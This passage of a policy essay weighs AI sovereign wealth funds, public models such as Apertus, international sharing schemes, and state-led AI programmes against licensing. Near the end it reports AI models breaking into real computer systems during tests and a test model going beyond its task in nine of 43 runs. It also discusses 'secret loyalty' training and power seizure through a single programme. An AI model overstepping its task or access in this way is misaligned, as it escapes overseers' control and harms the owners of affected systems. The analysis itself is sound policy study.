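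| Conditions on public money | Companies | Companies, within limits in the contract | Companies, unless the contract includes a royalty | Only if the contract covers them |

### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is the most detailed proposal for a public stake. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, the equipment inside them, or advanced robotics. The company would issue new shares to a public fund, without payment, until the fund held half of all its shares. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

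A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose the fund's directors on each company's board. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. This list does not include low prices or wide access, though the commission might treat them as part of fair competition.

Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund the same number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, owned equally by the fund and private investors, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of the other half, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, or $5 billion less than before. Selling shares would become an expensive way to pay for data centres. Companies might borrow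 instead, or build less and serve fewer people.

The promised payment of more than $1,000 per American assumes a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms make no profit. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) supports the idea but expects much less, with likely dividends at current valuations in the tens of billions of dollars a year.

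To illustrate the gap, suppose the companies together earn $200 billion a year, the United States has 340 million residents, the world has 8.3 billion people, and running the fund costs nothing.

| Case | Fund's yearly income | Per US resident | Per person if the whole world shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pay out a quarter of their profits | $25 billion | $74 | $3 |
| Companies pay out all their profits | $100 billion | $294 | $12 |
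| Sanders's estimate, 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $42 |

The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to reach Sanders's figure from dividends alone. The smallest payment would cover less than four months of a $20-a-month AI subscription. Congress would also have to approve the spending, and could put the money into housing or health care instead. A scheme like this can work, since Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund for decades. But Alaska's payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

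People outside the United States would get nothing in any of the three cases. This fits badly with one of the bill's main justifications. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists Sanders's three reasons for the fund, and the first is that AI companies trained their models on everyone else's work and should pay for it. Writers in Kenya and South Korea supplied some of that work, and the bill's findings state that the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity".

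OpenAI has suggested a much smaller government stake of 5% and wants other companies to match it. The Fulcrum estimates that such stakes in the leading firms would be worth about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that value each year, the rate Sanders proposes, would give each American $118. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary, and no deal is known to have followed.

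### What would the government do with its votes?

Wilkins and Tucker consider the money a fairly small part of the case for public ownership. Voters cannot elect OpenAI's board or decide whether Google's models favour engagement over accuracy, but a government shareholder could press both companies from the inside. It could also act quickly. Wilkins and Tucker cite US Steel, which the Trump administration forced to reopen a unionised plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control.

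Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, cites the same plant as a warning. He says it was unprofitable and that the administration stopped the company from closing it. Both sides therefore agree that a government stake gives an administration real power over a company, but they disagree about whether it should. The steelworkers gained in this case, but it is much less clear that steel buyers did. Most people's interest in AI is as users, which makes their position closer to that of the buyers.

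A government that owns shares also earns more when prices are high. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a public fund would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor and would favor looser regulation. Axios makes the similar point that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release. The bill partly addresses this by letting the fund's directors put public goals ahead of profit. But the fund would have promised voters a yearly payment, and the US government charged for Landsat images for about 20 years when much less money was at stake.

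The two camps also disagree about Norway's oil fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Wilkins and Tucker credit it with using its votes to limit executive pay and to press companies for net-zero emissions by 2050. Sanders and Schneier answer that its holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and have made Norway's government more reluctant to act on climate change. The fund typically owns only a percent or two of a company, so its record is weak evidence either way about what a 50% stake would do. The Hoover Institution also notes that Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue, while Senator Sanders would take the shares from the companies.

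Thierer's greatest worry is political control of information. If officials can influence a model's answers about an election or a war, they have a subtler tool than censorship. He quotes David Sacks, whom he describes as President Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". In his clearest current example, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. But the government owns no part of those broadcasters, so an administration can evidently bully a media company as its regulator. A seat on the board would give it another way to do so, which outsiders would find harder to see.

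Wilkins and Tucker accept much of this. They expect a bad administration might use the stakes to enrich the president's family, and they want Congress to supervise how the government votes. The Sanders bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law gives members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the same protection, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025.

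Opponents also argue that states run companies badly. Thierer cites OECD findings of political interference and inefficiency in state-owned enterprises. A second R Street analysis attributes Germany's slow broadband to the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom, and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. The comparison does not isolate the effect of state ownership, because the Norwegian and Swedish states were the largest shareholders in their national telephone companies. The analysis also counts Minitel as a failure, although millions of French people used it.

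Its account of Airbus is more balanced. European governments created the company to compete with American aircraft makers and then interfered in its decisions. In 2006, when production of the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. But Airbus also gave the world's airlines a second large supplier. This supports creating a state-backed competitor more than buying into the companies that already lead.

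Thierer, Sanders and Schneier all prefer broad taxes to public ownership. The choice of tax affects access. A tax on data-centre electricity, or on each piece of text a model processes, makes every answer more expensive to produce, and companies would pass some of that cost on to users in every country, whereas a tax on profits leaves the cost of an extra answer unchanged.

### Full nationalisation

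Ackerman opens his case for nationalisation with the danger of AI rather than a plan for sharing it. A government that owned the whole industry could still share a great deal, for example by giving models away as it does the GPS signal.

Public ownership would also remove the competition that now protects customers. Instead of switching to another company, they would have to persuade the government to change its policy. The supplier would answer to the same officials who ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Governments mostly shared civilian nuclear technology with their allies. GPS is the main counterexample, but the Pentagon can jam GPS in a particular region and has no equivalent for AI.

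### A public model

Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI public option," in which a government would build and run a model that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. The journalist Ezra Klein has made a similar proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) objected that people are right to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, and that a larger role for the state is concerning.

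A rich country could afford to run such a service. At 20 questions a day and a tenth of a cent per answer, as assumed earlier, serving every American would cost about $2.5 billion a year, and serving every internet user worldwide about $46 billion. Long programming tasks cost far more than short answers, so the service would need limits on use. The government would also have to pay to train the model, and to train a new one every few months to stay near the frontier.

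Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for preparing the data, under a licence that lets anyone use the model, including commercially. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. This is some help to speakers of languages that companies neglect, such as Romansh, though a model can be trained on a language and still handle it poorly.

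Apertus was cheap to train by industry standards. Its developers used several million processor-hours on Alps, an existing public supercomputer. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the final training run would have cost between $10 million and $20 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The Sanders bill covers models that needed at least 10²⁵, so Apertus is too small to fall under it.

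The developers found the larger version of Apertus roughly level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, in July 2024, on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but weaker in mathematics and programming. Sanders and Schneier concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, but praise its transparency and respect for copyright. Swisscom, a telephone company majority-owned by the Swiss government, offers Apertus to businesses. A non-profit called Public AI offers it to everyone else through a free website, but there is no sign that Apertus has an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's.

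Apertus has so far put little competitive pressure on the leading companies. Its value is closer to that of the EU's free Copernicus images, because it is less capable than the commercial alternatives but more secure. Switzerland also gave the model to foreigners on the same terms as its own citizens. It could do so partly because a copy costs almost nothing and partly because the model is too weak to raise serious security concerns. If a public laboratory built something as capable as Mythos 5, its government would have the same reasons to keep it secret that GCHQ had for keeping public-key encryption secret.

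### Conditions on money, contracts and licences

Governments can also bargain with companies without owning them or building anything themselves. The Trump administration has done this several times, mainly to raise revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share in August 2025, and AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences. Wilkins and Tucker report that Intel's shares have since risen to five times what the government paid. Taxpayers gained, but Intel did not have to lower prices or serve new customers. Under the chip sales agreement, the government even earns money by approving exports that it restricts on security grounds.

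A government could use the same bargaining power to secure access, by requiring discounts for schools and clinics, a version for independent researchers, or service in poorer countries at close to cost. Several earlier cases support this approach. Oxford's licence brought cheap vaccine to poorer countries until India halted exports. In 1956, the government used a lawsuit rather than a grant to win a settlement that made AT&T license its patents for free, which helped start-ups in particular.

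Governments give AI developers few grants to which they could attach conditions. But they also buy AI services and approve data centres, power connections and chip exports, and they could ask for wider access in return. So far they have mostly asked for money and security commitments.

### People in other countries

A national owner has a weak incentive to share benefits with foreigners. Suppose half of a company's customers live abroad, and a price cut would reduce its profit by $10 billion. American customers would save $5 billion and foreign customers the other $5 billion. If the American fund held a 50% stake and the company paid out all its profits, the fund would lose $5 billion, and private shareholders, many of them American, would lose the rest. A government that counted only its own citizens' gains and losses would keep the higher price and pay Americans a dividend, unless the cut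 would bring in many new customers.

Foreign governments might also trust American AI less if the US government owned half of it. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, discusses whether public stakes would encourage countries to build their own systems. European governments built Galileo partly because the US government controlled GPS, and civilians got better navigation as a result, but few countries could afford to build their own frontier AI.

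International proposals are meant to give people abroad a claim to AI's benefits that does not depend on one government's goodwill. Some would share money. Under a windfall clause, proposed by researchers at Oxford, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The main attraction is that companies give up little by promising before the profits exist, but someone would have to enforce the promise against a company that had become extremely rich.

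Of the proposals to share frontier AI systems, the international public body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* comes closest to a public service for the whole world. COVAX had much the same role with vaccines, and it had to wait behind rich countries that had ordered first. An AI body that tried to rent computing power during a shortage would probably have to wait behind earlier buyers too, so it would need long-term contracts or its own data centres before the shortage began.

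The most ambitious idea is a jointly owned AI developer. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, have suggested modeling it on Intelsat, a consortium that a group of mostly Western governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had created for the purpose, began with 61% of the shares and managed the system. Other countries joined anyway, because they got a working network far sooner than they could have built one. Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment depended on how much it used the system, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and a small country could join with a share of 0.05%.

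Intelsat also charged the same rates on quiet routes as on busy ones, so traffic across the Atlantic helped pay for links to Africa. It eventually had more than 140 members. Its weakness was that members had to consult it before setting up rival systems, which protected it from competition. Private satellites and undersea cables later undercut it on the busy routes, and its members privatised it in 2001.

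Intelsat is the best precedent for sharing an expensive technology that one country dominates, but the United States had a reason to share satellites that it may not have with AI. An international telephone call needs equipment at both ends, so every country that joined made the network more useful to Americans. An American company can sell AI to Americans without a partner in Kenya. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more bargaining power than Kenya because American AI companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips, and both could ask for shares and votes in return. Kenya would have to rely on more powerful members to insist on a rule like Intelsat's uniform charges.

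## Would a state-led frontier AI programme be safer?

A government does not need revenue from AI, so it could in principle delay a dangerous model longer than a company could. It could also guard the model's weights against theft. But if the government ran the only programme, few outsiders would know enough to challenge it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies that paid more got more of the technology and got it sooner. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others, and American security agencies would protect data centres on American soil. Belfield ranks private companies last for safety and security, and a purely national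 project last for peacefulness and the risk of misuse by its owner. The partnership ranks first for safety and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements from 2024.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, with several competing ones. It tentatively favours several projects and describes its analysis as rough.

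### Would one programme end the race?

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each could spend three months making its next model safer. Neither would fall behind if both did this, but a company that did it alone would lose ground to the other, so each has a reason to skip the work. Merging the companies removes that reason. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

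The argument for a merger holds only if nothing else would relieve the pressure. A law that made both companies wait three months would also relieve it, and Forethought considers such regulation feasible. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's models. Researchers at Amazon, which makes its own models, found a weakness in Fable 5, and the June export controls followed.

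A merger also would not end the race with China. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, and pooling its companies' chips would extend its lead to 15. The single programme could then spend up to 15 months on safety without losing the lead. But if China pooled its own resources in response and closed the gap by ten months, the programme would have only five. Forethought's researchers think China would probably speed up. They add that American leaders might find it harder to pause a programme they had justified as a way to beat China.

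Belfield expects an allied partnership to reduce this rivalry. Its members dominate the production of advanced chips, so they should have a clear lead. One country's leader also could not easily persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. This reasoning assumes that China would see an important difference between an American project and a partnership in which the US government has the final say.

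The value of any lead also depends on how long safety work takes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on this view even a well-run national programme would need an agreement with China.

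### Protecting the weights

The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or the higher levels needed to stop a determined state. A government programme could vet its staff, restrict their travel and make them work in sealed rooms. It would also have fewer separate systems to defend.

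But the government could supply the same protection to several companies, or require them to buy it. The security argument for a single programme works only if the government can't or won't do either. A single programme would also be a more valuable target, and a very large one might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller companies. Forethought's researchers think centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to attack the programme. Intelligence agencies lose secrets too, as the NSA did when its hacking tools were stolen.

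### Power and secrecy

Forethought's main objection to a single programme is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, it could keep its best models for itself. Its staff could more easily hide that they had trained an AI to serve one person or group (a "secret loyalty"), because nobody outside would have comparable expertise. At the extreme, whoever controlled the programme could use it to take permanent control of the country.

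This argument assumes that legal checks would fail once the programme became powerful. The programme's charter could require it to let private companies adapt and sell its models, and ban it from political lobbying. But the people in charge might ignore the charter, whereas a company that withholds its models loses business to a rival. Belfield answers that allies and companies could object or withdraw. That threat would be strongest while the programme still needed their money. Once the data centres were running in the United States, the allies' main leverage would be the next generation of chips.

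Forethought's preference for several projects also depends on its view of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, but acknowledge that many others put it higher. Someone who fears misalignment more than dictatorship could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for less racing between projects.

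Secrecy is a related danger. Belfield notes that the US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and the vice president. A state AI programme could classify its test results, and the government would both own the programme and appoint its inspectors. That is a closer conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission had in regulating private reactors. These problems would matter less if an outside body had the clearance to see everything and the authority to stop work. The US Navy has run reactors safely without such a body, but its engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier AI.

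### What the companies have done

Two leading companies held back models in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on more capable AI.

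These delays probably gain little time. Lifland reports a median estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and estimated a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day one. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. However, these forecasts cover only time, and six weeks of better security work could be more valuable than the few days of delay.

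Outsiders have trouble judging how safe the companies are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The three reviewers work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

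METR got much more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying this evidence could help other developers. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Commercial secrecy can therefore hide much of the evidence that a government might classify.

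Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank inspectors are effective because the government can punish banks, while monitors like METR have no such power behind them. Anthropic's lobbying partly supports this distrust. The company circulated a draft law much weaker than a bill already before Congress, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models.

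### What governments have done

Both private and public testers have let AI models do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models, which had internet access by mistake, got into real computer systems during tests that an outside partner had built. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a model internet access in its own test, and the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident, but it might have been less open about a secret model that its own government had built.

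The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is better evidence of how the US government might treat limits on a programme of its own. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to drop these limits, arguing that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

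Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want to do either of these things and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding what the military could do. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

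The Pentagon had a reasonable point, because voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's managers. But the law may permit uses of AI that lawmakers never considered, and Anthropic's refusal brought the disagreement to the public and the courts. Staff of a state programme could resign or blow the whistle, but they could not withhold the model. Even Anthropic's refusal had limited practical effect, since OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits.

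The dispute shows that the government was willing to punish a supplier for setting limits, though not that the Pentagon planned to misuse AI. That willingness makes it harder to trust that officials would respect the charter of a programme they owned. Less than four months later, the government used export controls to restrict other people's access to Anthropic's models.

### Licensing private developers

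Congress could leave development to companies and give a regulator the power to stop them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
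| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the speed of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator could set them |

None of these proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Companies will probably have replaced today's best models several times by then.

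A licence that applied to every American developer would reduce the pressure to cut corners without removing the competitors who can expose each other's mistakes. The regulator would also not own the models it judged. But the licence could not bind Chinese developers, and the Commerce Department has its own conflict of interest because it promotes American business. A president could also pressure the regulator, as Trump did when he dismissed a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025.

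The administration already has an informal version of licensing. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A law could add published standards and a right of appeal. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models so that decisions are not arbitrary. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputed judgements under any procedure, because the science of measuring AI risk is immature.

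Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Competition between certifiers might reveal which methods work, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier, so the government would have to be willing to revoke its authorisation. The lawsuit protection would also weaken one of a developer's reasons to be careful.

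Forethought suggests two compromises. A central body could approve the training of much more capable models while several companies kept building them. Alternatively, a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell.

### Evidence that would help to decide

The disagreement comes down to a few premises, and some of them are testable:

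| Question | Evidence for one state-led programme | Evidence for licensed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Can rules restrain competing companies? | Companies evade audits and waiting periods | Companies comply even when a rival is close behind |
| Can the government secure several companies? | Thefts continue despite government help | Several companies withstand attacks by government test teams |
| How would China respond to a merger? | China keeps to its existing plans | China pools its laboratories or steps up its spying |
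| Would checks on a state programme work? | Courts and Congress enforce limits on secret AI work | Officials hide failures or punish critics |

Audits and simulated attacks could provide evidence on rules and security within months, but the best evidence on China's response and the strength of the checks would come only after the government had created the programme. A government could merge licensed companies later if licensing failed, but breaking up a single programme would require the people who controlled it to give up power. This is a reason to try licensing first, unless dangerous AI is likely to arrive before the rules can take effect.
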